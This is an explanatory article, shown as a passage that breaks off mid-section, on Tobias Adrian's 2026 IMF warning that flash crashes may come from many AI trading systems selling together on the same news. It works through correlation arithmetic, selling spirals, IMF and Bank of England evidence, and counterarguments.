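# Tobias Adrian's warning of market crashes from many AI systems reacting at once

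## What Tobias Adrian warned of

On 23 July 2026 Tobias Adrian, then head of financial stability work at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), published *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, a post on the Fund's blog about artificial intelligence in banking and markets. Part of the post concerned flash crashes, which are deep falls in prices that happen within minutes or hours and often end in a quick partial recovery. Adrian (2026) wrote that future flash crashes may be caused less by coding errors than by "many AI systems reacting in parallel to the same information".

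An AI system here means a trading or investment program that learns from data. This includes large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and can read a news story and answer in words. Older trading programs, which follow fixed rules, are algorithms but not AI systems.

Many AI systems reacting at once can cause a crash even if each does exactly what its owner built it to do, selling on bad news within its own limits. A firm can look for a coding error in its own software before release and fix it afterwards, but this kind of crash comes from the systems' combined selling. Each system could therefore pass its firm's tests and still contribute to the crash.

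### What he claimed and what he left open

Adrian's warning is about periods of market stress, when he says the speed of AI-driven trading ties markets more tightly together. He calls AI's effect on trading so far "evolutionary rather than disruptive", and thinks it mostly does good in normal conditions, when it can make assets easier to sell, cut the cost of trading and help prices absorb news sooner. As evidence of the danger, he cites IMF analysis of AI-based funds, which are investment funds that rely mainly on AI to choose their holdings. Some of these funds change their holdings much faster than traditional funds do.

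He does not name any crash that has happened this way, or give a probability, date or size for a future one. He also does not rule out coding errors, since his wording is "less from coding errors".

The AI systems in Adrian's sentence receive the same headline, reach the same answer and sell in the same few seconds. They need not watch each other to do this, and Adrian does not claim that they copy one another, although his word "herding" might suggest it. In its strict sense, herding means following others instead of acting on one's own information, but official reports often use the word for any trading that goes the same way at the same time. "Synchronised selling" is a better term here because it leaves open whether any of the systems copied others.

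Adrian also says in the post that even a sophisticated firm may find it hard to explain what its own AI-based strategy did when markets were under strain, so supervisors may be slow to spot a problem or to diagnose it afterwards. More hopefully, he says that well-governed AI could diversify decision-making over time. This is in tension with his flash-crash warning, which depends on AI systems deciding alike. Both could be true of different systems or different periods, but Adrian does not work out which tendency would be stronger.

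The rest of the post covers cyberattacks, supervisors' own use of AI, and the financial industry's reliance on a few cloud, data and model providers. His main worry about that reliance is that an outage or attack at one provider could disable many institutions at once. This is a separate problem from many firms trading alike, though a shared provider might lead to that too.

On markets, Adrian asked central banks and supervisors to watch AI-driven strategies more closely, map where those strategies might move together, build AI's speed and interactions into their stress tests (which estimate how firms or markets would fare in a severe hypothetical scenario), and collect better data on who uses which models. The trade publication Central Banking highlighted these requests in the headline of its report on his post, *Central banks' AI policies must 'catch up' with times*.

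### Who was speaking, and when

Adrian had spent nine years as the IMF's Financial Counsellor and Director of its Monetary and Capital Markets Department, a post he took in 2017 after holding senior positions at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The department advises more than 100 countries a year, according to Financial Nigeria's *Tobias Adrian to leave the IMF in August*. His official IMF biography, *Tobias Adrian* (2025), lists financial surveillance, regulation, bank resolution and digital money among his responsibilities. He also led the Global Financial Stability Report, the Fund's regular survey of risks to financial markets.

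By July, Adrian was due to leave his IMF post. The IMF had announced on 8 June that he would step down on 31 August, as Lawder reported for Reuters, and the German news item *Flash Crash durch KI-Integration* (2026) called him the outgoing official when it reported the warning. On 24 September, the IMF (2026) announced that its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, intended to appoint Isabel Schnabel of the European Central Bank to the post from 4 January 2027.

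Adrian spoke about AI again in *The IMF's Tobias Adrian on the rise of new financial stability risks* (Jeffery, 2026), an interview published on 26 November. Jeffery introduces him as an "IMF adviser" who sees threats to resilience in fiscal strains, leverage, geopolitics, and weaknesses connected with AI and tokenisation (the recording of assets as digital tokens). This list does not separate parallel trading from other ways AI might cause financial trouble, so the flash-crash warning is best dated to July, when he still held the office.

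### The IMF's other AI warning

In October the IMF issued a second warning containing the words "AI" and "market turmoil". It released its *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2026* (2026) on the 13th, at its annual meetings in Bangkok. Athanasios Vamvakidis and Jason Wu, two officials of Adrian's old department, presented the report. At a glance, coverage such as IANS's *IMF warns AI boom could spark market turmoil* (2026) could be mistaken for a follow-up to the July post.

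Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, worry that investment in AI will falter or its profits will disappoint, and that the shares and debt of AI companies will then fall. Their summary of the report does not mention AI trading, and the report's two analytical chapters deal with hedge funds and tokenisation.

IMF staff reviewed 14 deals since 2023 in which large investors financed AI firms that promised to buy chips or computing services in return. Stan (2026) reports in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* that the investors, led by the biggest data-centre operators, put in about $300 billion of equity alongside $650 billion of debt and secured $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. If such an AI firm gets into trouble, its backer loses on its stake and its expected sales at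 the same time.

Adrian's flash crash could begin and end in an afternoon, in shares that have nothing to do with AI. A retreat from AI investment would do its damage over months or years, and could happen in a market where every trader was human. Vamvakidis told the press conference that the first losses might stay within technology shares, Ge (葛, 2026) reported in *IMF答一财* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The wider harm would come afterwards, as households felt poorer, companies cut investment and lenders grew warier. In an IMF scenario for such a retreat, world output loses up to 0.4 percentage points by 2028.

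The two might still occur together. A bad earnings report from an AI company is the kind of news to which many trading systems would respond at once. Even then, the news would be about the price of AI shares, and the behaviour of the trading systems would determine how sharply the market reacted.

### How a sale meets a buyer

The warning depends on how trading works on a modern exchange, where buyers and sellers rarely meet directly. They send orders to an electronic list called the order book. A buyer who is willing to wait posts a bid, which states a price and a number of shares. A seller who wants to sell immediately takes the highest bid, then the next highest, and so on down the list.

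Suppose buyers are bidding for 300 shares of a company at $99.99, 500 at $99.98, 1,000 at $99.95 and 2,000 at $99.80. Someone selling 200 shares gets $99.99 for each. Someone selling 3,000 instead uses up the first three bids and part of the fourth, receives about $99.90 a share on average, and leaves the best bid at $99.80. The price has dropped 19 cents without any news about the company. Traders call this price impact, and they call a market liquid when a normal sale has little impact.

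Now suppose ten sellers each want to sell 3,000 shares. If they arrive over the course of a day, new bids come in between their sales and the price may hardly move. If all ten arrive in the same second, they meet bids for only 3,800 shares, and the other 26,200 must go to lower bidders, if there are any. This is why speed and simultaneity matter so much in Adrian's argument. A fund that trades ten times faster also leaves less time for new bids to arrive.

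Many of the bids come from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell at the same time and profit from the small gap between their two prices. They do not want to own the shares for long. If a market maker buys at $99.99, hoping to resell a cent or two higher, and the price falls to $99.50, it loses as much as it earns on dozens of ordinary trades. Worse, when many traders suddenly sell, they may know something the market maker does not. The sensible response is to bid lower, bid for fewer shares, or stop bidding. Exchange rules often require some firms to keep quoting, but a quote can be for few shares and far from the last price.

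Liquidity tends to vanish when people most want it. The fall in prices can then feed itself, because lower prices trigger standing instructions to sell and lead lenders to ask investors who have borrowed for more cash, which some of them raise by selling. In an article from the LSE (the London School of Economics), a researcher describes the flash crash of 2010 in roughly these terms, with one feedback loop setting off the next among trading programs that nobody had coordinated. Prices partly recover when the urgent selling ends and slower investors, having checked that little has changed at the companies, decide that the shares are cheap.

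### Where AI comes into trading

In *Monsters in the deep?*, a Bank of England speech, Hall treated markets and neural networks (the layered programs behind most recent AI) as two kinds of mechanism for processing information. AI can enter a trade at any point where somebody has information to process, and it matters a good deal where it enters.

The oldest use of AI in trading is forecasting. A machine-learning model looks for patterns in past prices and orders and produces a signal, such as a guess that a share will rise over the next minute. More recently, firms have used LLMs to read earnings calls, company filings and economic news as they appear and turn them into something a trader or another program can act on. A system may also choose the holdings itself, as in an AI-based fund. Other programs carry out orders that somebody has already given, usually by cutting them into small pieces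 to limit their effect on the price. Some firms train these programs by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the system repeats actions that have earned rewards.

Some of these uses carry more risk than others. An LLM that summarises a central bank statement for a fund manager doesn't trade, and the manager may disagree with the summary or wait before acting on it. An execution program sells only what it has been instructed to sell, and a good one slows down when bids are scarce. The warning applies most directly to systems that read news and place orders without human involvement. It applies less directly to people who consult similar models and then place orders themselves, since they will at least do so at different times. The share of investment firms that report "using AI" in a survey is therefore a poor measure of how much selling AI could set off in a single minute.

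### Three positions and four questions

Other officials have voiced the same fear as Adrian. Three weeks before his post, the Bank of England's deputy governor Sarah Breeden cautioned that autonomous trading agents could amplify market swings if they react in unison (Constantin, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). In November the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr gave a speech, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026). EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) highlighted his concern about traders who rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data. The first position is that AI systems are similar enough, and fast enough, to sell together.

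The second view is that AI will steady markets, or at least change them little. Some of the support for this view comes from Adrian's own department at the IMF. Its *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2024*, produced under his leadership, listed deeper liquidity and better risk management among AI's likely benefits. It also warned that markets could become faster and more volatile under stress, but judged that existing regulation already addressed many of the risks.

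The third position is that AI poses worse dangers than systems behaving alike. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, to argue that AI makes crises faster and more severe. They attribute this partly to common data and speed, and partly to strategy, since a system may sell because it expects others to sell. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, fears AI agents that learn how humans think while humans cannot understand or reliably predict them.

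A person could hold parts of all these positions, but they differ on four questions. The first is whether past sudden crashes came from errors, as Adrian's contrast implies, or whether common reactions were already causing them before AI arrived. The second is whether AI systems that receive the same information act alike, which researchers can test by experiment. The third is how much synchronised selling it would take to cause a crash, since even perfectly synchronised selling by small funds might not move prices. The fourth is how much of this the authorities can see coming, and which of their tools would stop a crash that lasts ten minutes.

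## The case that AI systems will sell together

Officials at the IMF and the Bank of England have made parts of the case for Adrian's warning in reports from 2024 and 2025 and in later speeches and posts. Together, their arguments describe a chain of events that leads from a single item of news to a crash.

### From a headline to a crash

Suppose a central bank publishes the minutes of its last meeting at 2 p.m., and a passage on page nine suggests that interest rates will rise sooner than investors expected. Higher rates tend to make shares worth less. Several hundred funds have AI systems that read the minutes as soon as they appear, and most of these systems conclude that their funds should hold fewer shares. The minutes are a common signal, which is information that many traders receive at once.

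Markets may already process real minutes in this way. IMF staff studied how the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, moved after the Federal Reserve released its minutes. They found that the movement in the first 45 seconds had become a better guide to the movement after 15 minutes since 2017, though they had only 15 releases on each side of that date. They chose 2017 because researchers published the design behind LLMs that year. But few traders can have used an LLM for this purpose until well afterwards, so LLMs may not be why the market absorbed the minutes faster.

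Most of the systems in the example agree because they have so much in common. Their developers trained them on the same price history, since there is only one. Many of the funds buy data from the same vendors, and some may use the same commercial LLM to read the minutes. If the shared data do not cover a full cycle of boom and bust, every model trained on them has the same gap and may misjudge the same crisis. When IMF staff collected detailed views from 27 organisations involved with AI in markets, herding and market concentration emerged as a key risk. Respondents were especially worried about a future in which most strategies came from open-source AI trained on similar data. This was an opinion about what might happen, and nobody had measured how similar the systems were.

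Risk limits can make AI systems sell together even when their forecasts differ. Suppose one fund's model predicts that shares will recover by evening and another's predicts that they will keep falling. If both funds must cut their holdings when prices swing by more than a set amount, both will sell after a large enough swing. Such rules are common. The IMF cites a Dutch regulator's survey of energy traders, in which 14 of 15 algorithms had limits on the size of their positions and 13 had limits on price. Firms also program many algorithms to shrink their positions or shut down when they encounter new kinds of price movements.

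By five seconds past two, the first sell orders have reached the exchange. Human fund managers would also have sold after reading the same minutes, but one would have been at lunch and another would have wanted to talk to a colleague first, and these delays would have spread the selling over the afternoon. Adrian (2026) said that AI can shorten the time between information, decision and action. He made the point in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra three weeks before his blog post.

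Market makers respond to this wave of selling by lowering or withdrawing their bids. Some of their programs also have limits and switch off when they reach them. IMF staff found some evidence of this behaviour in American share trading. Fast traders normally post and cancel orders all day. When investors expect large price swings, cancellations fall relative to completed trades, and more traders hide their orders from the public order book. Staff read this as a sign that liquidity from algorithms is "flighty" under stress. The evidence is indirect, because the ratio of cancellations to trades would also fall if the number of trades jumped.

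With fewer bids, the price drops further than the minutes alone would justify. Systems that follow trends sell because the price is falling, and systems that had found nothing important on page nine now take the drop as a sign that something is wrong. Each round of sales pushes the price down again and brings in more sellers. IMF staff describe a version of this in which AI models all move money into safe assets at the same time and start a "self-fulfilling spiral of fire sales", which are sales by owners who cannot wait for a better price.

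Risk limits protect each fund that uses them, since a fund that sells early loses less than one that sells late. Every owner could therefore defend every sale, yet the market would be safer if fewer funds had the same limits. Economists call this kind of side effect an externality, because the seller gets the benefit of selling early and other people bear part of the cost.

Investors already sell together without AI, but more slowly. After war broke out between Iran and the United States and Israel, hedge funds that held similar positions in British government bonds unwound some of them and cut their borrowing against those bonds by £19 billion, or 21%, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). The market coped, so similar positions and a common shock were not enough to cause a crash on that occasion, when the selling took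 weeks and lenders kept lending. The argument about AI is that a similar unwinding could happen in seconds.

### Why correlation matters more than the number of funds

More AI systems could make a market steadier, because one system's mistakes could cancel out another's. A short piece of algebra shows when this happens.

Suppose N funds each place one order in the same minute. Purchases count as positive and sales as negative, and we assume the orders average zero over time. Let s be the standard deviation of each fund's order, a measure of the typical size of a purchase or sale. Let r be the correlation between any two funds' orders. When r is 0, knowing one fund's order doesn't help predict another's, and when r is 1, all the funds place the same order.

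The variance of an order is its standard deviation squared, s². The variance of the total is the sum of the N separate variances plus a term of r s² for every ordered pair of different funds, of which there are N(N − 1). So

variance of total order flow = N s² + N(N − 1) r s² = N s² [1 + (N − 1) r].

The square root of this is the standard deviation of the total, which measures how lopsided the market's orders typically are. The table gives it for hypothetical funds whose orders each have a standard deviation of $10 million.

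| Number of funds | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100 million | $141 million | $554 million |
| 1,000 | $316 million | $1.05 billion | $5.5 billion |

When the funds act independently, ten times as many of them produce an imbalance only about three times as large, because most of the extra buying and selling cancels out. At a correlation of 0.3, the same increase makes the imbalance almost ten times as large. Even a correlation of 0.01, which a researcher could easily miss in real data, more than triples the imbalance among 1,000 funds.

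A correlation of 0.3 between funds' orders has a modest effect on any single fund but a large one on their combined trading. Each fund's order can be treated as the sum of a part that all the funds share and a part that is the fund's own. At r = 0.3, the shared part accounts for 30% of the variance of a fund's order and the fund's own judgement for the other 70%, so a fund studied alone would look mostly independent. But when 1,000 such funds trade, their private judgements largely cancel out and the shared part does not. Private judgement then accounts for only about a quarter of 1% of the variance of the total order.

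The group of 1,000 funds has ten times as much money as the group of 100. To keep the total the same, suppose instead that each of the 100 funds splits into ten smaller ones, making 1,000 funds whose orders each have a standard deviation of $1 million. If the funds act independently, the split reduces the typical imbalance from $100 million to $32 million. At r = 0.3 it falls only from $554 million to $548 million, so breaking up large funds does little good if the smaller funds' orders remain correlated.

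This arithmetic explains Adrian's contrast between coding errors and parallel reactions. An error in one firm's software adds one bad order, and errors that different firms make separately tend to partly offset each other, while a shared reaction grows in proportion to the number of funds. The contrast weakens when many firms buy software from one vendor, because an error in that software would also be shared, and the formula gives the same result for a shared error as for a shared, correct reading of the news.

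The formula also suggests why the danger could go unnoticed. The danger depends on the value of r in a crisis, which may be much higher than on an ordinary day. IMF staff think AI may lead to more varied strategies in normal times, as models find new opportunities, but to similar decisions under stress. Suppose a supervisor measured the 100 funds in a calm year, found r close to zero and prepared for an imbalance of $100 million. If r then rose to 0.3 in a crisis, the supervisor would have underestimated the imbalance by a factor of more than five.

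Only experiments and trading data can show whether r is high among real AI systems; the algebra cannot. The algebra also gives every pair of funds the same correlation, whereas real markets would have clusters of similar funds and some funds that habitually take the other side. Whether a lopsided flow of orders lowers prices also depends on who is willing to buy.

### How selling feeds on itself

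Correlation determines the size of the first wave of selling, and later waves depend on how much more selling each sale triggers. Suppose each dollar of sales lowers the price enough to trigger m dollars of additional sales. If m = 0.5, a first wave of $100 million triggers $50 million, which triggers $25 million, and so on, and the total approaches $200 million.

In general, if F is the first sale and T is the total, then T = F + mT, because all the selling together triggers further sales of m times its size. This gives T = F / (1 − m) for any m below 1. As m approaches 1, the total grows without limit, and small changes in m matter much more. Raising m from 0.5 to 0.6 takes the total from 2 to 2.5 times the first sale, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 takes the total from 5 to 10 times the first sale.

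The value of m depends on how far each dollar of sales lowers prices and how much selling a given fall in price triggers. Suppose a sale of $100 million lowers prices by 0.2%, and each fall of 0.1% leads other funds to sell $25 million. The sale then triggers $50 million of further selling, so m is 0.5. If market makers withdraw half their bids, the same sale lowers prices by 0.4% and triggers $100 million, so m is 1. Their withdrawal alone is enough to keep going a fall that would otherwise have died out, even though none of the funds has changed its rules or become more nervous.

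This is why thinly traded markets worry Adrian. In Sintra he said that the speed and automation of share and currency trading might spread to assets that are harder to sell, because generative AI makes it quicker to write, test and deploy a trading strategy. IMF staff had earlier given corporate bonds as an example. These bonds are hard to trade automatically because their legal terms vary so much, but an LLM can read the terms. A sale moves the price further in thinly traded markets, which makes m larger. Many of these trades also take place outside exchanges, where the safeguards that halt trading in shares may not exist.

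The multiplier does not depend on time, so it gives the same total whether the selling takes a minute or a month. In practice, the speed matters a great deal. At m = 0.8, it takes eleven rounds of selling to reach 90% of the total. If each round takes a day, because investors look at closing prices and decide overnight, eleven rounds take more than two weeks, and bargain hunters have plenty of time to raise money and step in. If each round takes two seconds, the selling reaches 90% of the total in 22 seconds.

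Those bargain hunters, who buy when prices fall, are the most important thing the simple model leaves out. If each dollar of sales triggers 80 cents of further selling and 50 cents of buying, the net value of m is 0.3, and the final imbalance is about 1.4 times the first sale instead of five times. The case for AI-driven crashes therefore depends on buyers being slower than sellers, or relying on the same signals and staying away together. AI systems that specialise in finding underpriced shares would make a crash less likely.

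Sellers also run out of things to sell, unless they are selling borrowed shares, and exchanges halt trading after steep falls. The value of m would not stay fixed either, because a fund that sells half its shares in the first minute has fewer left to sell in the second. An unlimited total at m = 1 indicates that selling will continue until a buyer or a rule stops it, or the sellers have nothing left to sell.

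### What the IMF found in AI-based funds

In his July post, Adrian claims that some AI-based funds change their holdings much faster than traditional ones, but he gives no figures. IMF staff had published evidence on this in chapter 3 of the October 2024 Global Financial Stability Report, in a study of exchange-traded funds (ETFs), funds whose own shares trade on an exchange.

The staff counted an ETF as "AI-powered" if it used AI techniques to choose its investments, decide how much of each to hold and adjust the mix, aiming to beat a benchmark. People use "AI ETF" both for these funds and for funds that buy shares in AI companies, but an AI-powered ETF might own only banks and supermarkets.

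In the financial years 2019 to 2023, these funds replaced their holdings about once a month, according to the IMF's *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (2024), a blog post that accompanied the chapter. A typical actively managed ETF replaced its holdings much less than once a year. This difference fits the idea that AI leads funds to act on new information more often.

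The staff also tracked three AI-powered ETFs through the first half of 2020, alongside the VIX, an index of how large a swing in share prices investors expect. All three funds traded more in March, when COVID-19 sent markets into a panic. The IMF chapter calls this "some evidence" that such funds trade more when markets are under strain, and the blog post says it suggests AI could increase herd-like selling.

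Three funds in one crisis is a very small sample, and turnover does not quite fit the claim because it measures how much a fund trades, not what it trades. Three funds could all double their turnover while one sold airlines to buy software, another did the reverse and the third moved between drug companies. Evidence of synchronised selling would have to show that the funds sold the same shares on the same days. It would also have to compare them with ordinary funds in the same month, since many human managers also rearranged their portfolios in March 2020.

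Replacing all of a fund's holdings once a month is fast for a fund manager, but it is also very slow compared with a flash crash. The AI-powered ETFs together held less than $1 billion, so at that pace they would replace less than about $50 million of holdings on an average day. Adrian's warning is about systems that react within seconds, and monthly turnover is little evidence of how those systems would behave.

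However, a footnote in the IMF chapter cites a 2022 study by Chen and Ren of AI-powered mutual funds, which investors buy from the fund company instead of on an exchange. Those funds traded less than funds with human managers, and outperformed them partly for that reason. Whether AI makes a fund trade more apparently depends on what the fund's owners built the AI to do.

The ETF figures are best read as an early hint that some AI strategies trade more, especially under stress. They mostly describe funds from before LLMs were widely used, and Adrian added no newer numbers when he restated the finding in July 2026. His argument that AI systems will sell together is based much more on reasoning about common signals and shared models than on what the IMF observed in these funds.

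### The Bank of England on shared models

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, whose task is to find threats to the British financial system as a whole, has given the fullest official account of why AI systems might be alike. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), published in April of that year, the committee described three routes. Many firms might use the same few models, either open-source ones or ones that they buy from vendors. They might use different models but train them on the same data. Or they might each build their own and arrive at nearly the same design, because they are all solving the same problem and hiring from the same pool of engineers who read the same research. (The remark about engineers is an illustration; the committee speaks only of a general convergence.)

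The committee's concern differs slightly from Adrian's, which is that systems will react alike when news arrives. The committee worries that they will buy the same assets beforehand. If many firms have each concluded that a certain bond is cheap, they will all own it when a shock comes, many of them with borrowed money. They may then have to sell it together even if their models disagree about the news. The two mechanisms reinforce each other. A fund can usually sell only what it already owns, so funds that react identically but hold different assets would do less damage to any one market.

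The problem remains even if each firm is managed carefully. According to the Bank of England report, a firm may lack the information or the incentive to consider how its sales will affect everyone else. A bank can test its own model's accuracy, but it cannot easily find out how many competitors use a similar one. The committee added that AI models may cope especially badly with unprecedented events, which is also when a shared weakness would do the most harm.

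The same report raises a serious problem for this argument. The Bank's staff talked to people in the industry about high-frequency traders and quantitative hedge funds, the firms most likely to trade at the speeds Adrian has in mind. These firms mostly build their models in-house. Their experiments had not found one technique that beat the others across a range of tasks, so there was no obvious choice for all of them to adopt. When they used neural networks, they mostly did so within fixed rules and with a person involved. Among these firms, the Bank did not find a monoculture, in which most firms depend on the same or very similar models.

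LLMs are the most likely source of a common element in firms' trading. A trading firm can build its own price-forecasting model with a modest team, but the most powerful LLMs cost so much to develop that firms generally rent them from a few suppliers. Fifty firms might have fifty different in-house trading models but use one vendor's LLM to score the tone of central bank statements. Their strategies would look different to any inspector, and on most days they would trade differently. But if the LLM misread a statement, or correctly scored one as alarming, the same element would enter all fifty firms' orders at once. As the arithmetic above shows, that element could dominate the total even if it were a small part of each firm's decision.

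Regulators could make firms' AI systems more alike. Adrian said in July that if supervisors favour a short list of approved AI providers, or nudge firms towards similar models and tools, they may increase the chance that many firms fail together. A cautious compliance department will prefer the model that its supervisor has already accepted at a rival bank. Even if each approval is sound, the market could end up with less variety.

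The committee updated its view in March 2026, when it saw little evidence that firms were using advanced AI, such as LLMs and autonomous agents, in their main trading and investment decisions. According to the Bank of England record, a chief reason was that firms thought the risks of relying on systems they could neither interpret nor predict outweighed the likely gains. The committee expected this to change, perhaps quickly, as the technology improved. It also worried that a firm deciding whether to use AI agents would weigh its own profits and losses but ignore the harm to others from a market more prone to sharp movements. It asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates conduct in British markets, to study the use of such agents in trading and payments.

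Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told a parliamentary committee in a letter of 1 April that the Bank was developing simulations with foreign counterparts to learn when AI trading agents would herd (Breeden 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The committee had accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach. In a speech at the Sintra forum on the same day as Adrian's, she said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research, though she thought this could change quickly (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*).

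The Bank returned to the subject in November, when committee member Jonathan Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could threaten the supply of liquidity and amplify volatility, according to a report in a derivatives trade publication, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). In its own assessment that month, the committee examined what might happen when many AI agents respond to similar information or deal with one another across firms, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

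## The case that AI will steady markets or change little

Adrian accepts much of the case against his own warning. On 1 July 2026, three weeks before his blog post, the news service MNI published an interview with him. Pinol reports in *Policymakers Must Not Stifle AI* that Adrian wanted policymakers to stay alert to AI's risks to financial stability, but to avoid rules that are based only on downside scenarios and stifle productivity gains. The day before the interview appeared, he told the Sintra forum that policymakers' task was "not to slow innovation", and that AI could help risk managers spot patterns in complicated trading books that they would otherwise miss.

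### What AI does on an ordinary day

Adrian grants that in normal conditions AI can improve liquidity, lower trading costs and make prices reflect news sooner. These benefits could come partly from market makers. A market maker keeps a gap between its buying and selling prices, partly to protect itself against better-informed traders. If a machine-learning model gives the firm a better estimate of what a share is worth, the firm can narrow the gap and bid for more shares.

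Small savings of this kind add up. Suppose a pension fund trades $1 billion of shares a year and AI cuts its trading costs by 0.02% of that amount, or $200,000. If the fund sells $10 million of shares during a flash crash at 5% below the normal price, it loses $500,000, or two and a half years of savings. If it doesn't sell that day, it loses nothing. A regulator who counted only the crash losses would misjudge the overall effect on most investors.

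However, the savings come on calm days and are little evidence that anyone will be buying on a bad one. They could even make a bad day worse if funds used to cheap trading build up larger positions, believing they can always sell.

Adrian also grants that AI could in time reduce human biases and make decisions more varied, if firms guard against faulty models and are open about how they use them. Others think markets will get this variety without much help from regulators. In a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that AI probably makes a crash less likely on balance. He was answering Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), who had called a crash caused by AI "nearly unavoidable". Industry bodies tend to make the milder claim that AI changes little. ICI Global, which represents investment funds,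 told the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, that many of AI's risks "remain prospective" and depend on how widely firms adopt it.

### Why the same news leads some investors to buy

Investors want different things, so they can agree on what news means and still trade in opposite directions. When central bank minutes point to higher interest rates, a fund that trades on short-term forecasts may sell shares. A life insurer that has to pay pensions decades from now may welcome the chance to buy bonds that pay more, and an index fund does nothing.

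Some investors buy because the price has fallen. Suppose a fund aims to keep 60% of its money in shares, and holds $600 million of shares and $400 million of bonds. If shares fall by 5% and bonds hold steady, the fund has $570 million of shares out of a total of $970 million. It needs $582 million to get back to 60%, so it buys $12 million of shares. Adrian worries about AI-based funds that rebalance quickly, but fast rebalancing is dangerous only when funds sell as prices fall. If this fund rebalanced quickly, it would buy in the first minutes of a crash instead of at the end of the month.

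Even a minority of buyers greatly reduces net sales. If 1,000 AI systems each sell $10 million of shares, other investors have to buy $10 billion. If 300 of the systems each buy that much instead, net sales fall to $4 billion, because each switch removes a sale and adds a purchase.

Thierry Foucault, a finance professor at HEC Paris, thinks differences in data could lead AI systems to behave differently even when firms use the same algorithm. In a panel discussion in May, the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), he said one online marketplace offers more than 4,000 sets of "alternative data", or information from outside the usual prices and company accounts. Unless fund managers all choose the same sets, he expects their signals to become more varied. Foucault said he had not researched the question directly. He also pointed out that data could become more alike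 because algorithms' trades become market data from which other algorithms learn.

Variety in data probably matters most on ordinary days. A fund with unusual data on shoppers may buy a retailer's shares while its competitors sell, but those data are of little use in the second after a central bank publishes its minutes, when every system is processing the same text. Differences in investors' goals are more durable, but many of the investors who would buy are slow to act. Pension trustees may welcome a 10% fall but be unable to act on it until their next meeting.

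Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and research fellow at MIT who spoke on the same panel, doubted that there would be enough variety. In a market simulation he described, traders quickly began to act alike once AI systems that could watch the whole market made up about 6% of it. Those systems adapt to what they see others doing, so the result is more about copying than about systems independently reacting the same way.

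### Why firms profit from being different

Cowen's strongest argument is that trading firms have an incentive to use different models. A firm that uses the same model as everyone else will tend to buy when prices are already too high and sell when they are already too low. In *Will AI cause a market crash* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he says that a firm that discovers its competitors using a common model can find the model's weaknesses and trade against them. He also expects the number of underlying AI models to grow.

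Kedrosky gave the Atlanta panel an example of how quickly a strategy can stop making money once many traders copy it. On prediction markets, where people bet on future events, some bets are about whether an official will say a particular word at a press conference. Bettors overpaid for words they recognised, so anyone who bet "no" on every word made money. About two hours after the Wall Street Journal reported this, many programs that people had written with the help of AI began betting "no" on everything, and the easy profit disappeared.

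Cowen would presumably see this as competition working as it should. But the profit disappeared because so many people had adopted the same strategy, all within an afternoon. Competition makes a crowded strategy less profitable after the crowd has formed. It also discourages crowding only in the things firms compete over. A hedge fund has good reason to make its forecasts differ from its competitors', since that is how it earns its fees, but much less reason to invent an unusual risk limit or avoid a popular LLM.

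The Managed Funds Association, an American trade body whose members include many hedge funds, makes a similar argument about secrecy. In a letter to the US Treasury, MFA (2024) called concerns about herding "entirely unfounded" because investment firms guard their ideas and test AI models in closed systems before training them on private data. This stops one firm from learning another's strategy, but the strategies may still be similar if both firms privately adapted the same open-source model. MFA was also arguing against new rules for its members, and it offered no measurements of how much their trades differ. On the Atlanta panel, Hariom Tatsat, who works on AI risk at Barclays, said he thought generative AI made herding a bigger problem, and he advised firms to use models from several vendors for important decisions.

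If enough funds must sell when prices fall by 3%, a competitor who knows this can keep cash ready and bid at 4% below the starting price. This strategy becomes more profitable as the selling becomes more predictable. Cowen points to the flash crash of 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points, but the episode lasted only 36 minutes because other traders stepped in to buy.

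This is good evidence that buyers eventually come, but weaker evidence against Adrian, since a deep fall followed by a quick recovery is exactly what he means by a flash crash. Cowen and Adrian could agree on what happened that afternoon and disagree only about how much it mattered. People who sold at the bottom still lost money.

A competitor who sees forced selling coming can also profit by selling first, with borrowed shares if necessary, and buying back after the fall. The early selling deepens the fall before the buying steadies the price. Which of the two strategies earns more depends on how much selling is still to come, which nobody knows during a crash.

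### Why the bargain hunters may not come

Economists use the limits of arbitrage to explain why a cheap share can go unbought. "Arbitrage" here means buying something that is too cheap and waiting for its price to recover, and the limits are the practical reasons why people who are right about the price may be unable to act on it.

Suppose a share falls from $100 to $80 for no good reason, and a fund correctly believes that it is still worth $100. The fund buys $100 million of the shares, using $50 million of its own money and $50 million from a lender. The lender requires the fund's own money to always cover at least half the value of the shares. Then the price falls another 10%, to $72.

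The shares are now worth $90 million. The fund still owes $50 million, so only $40 million of the value is its own. The lender's rule lets it hold only $80 million of shares against that $40 million. Unless the fund can find more cash, it must sell $10 million of shares at $72 to repay part of the loan. It has become one of the forced sellers even though it was right about the price. Its managers could see this coming, so they might have bought less at $80 or waited, which would have given the price less support.

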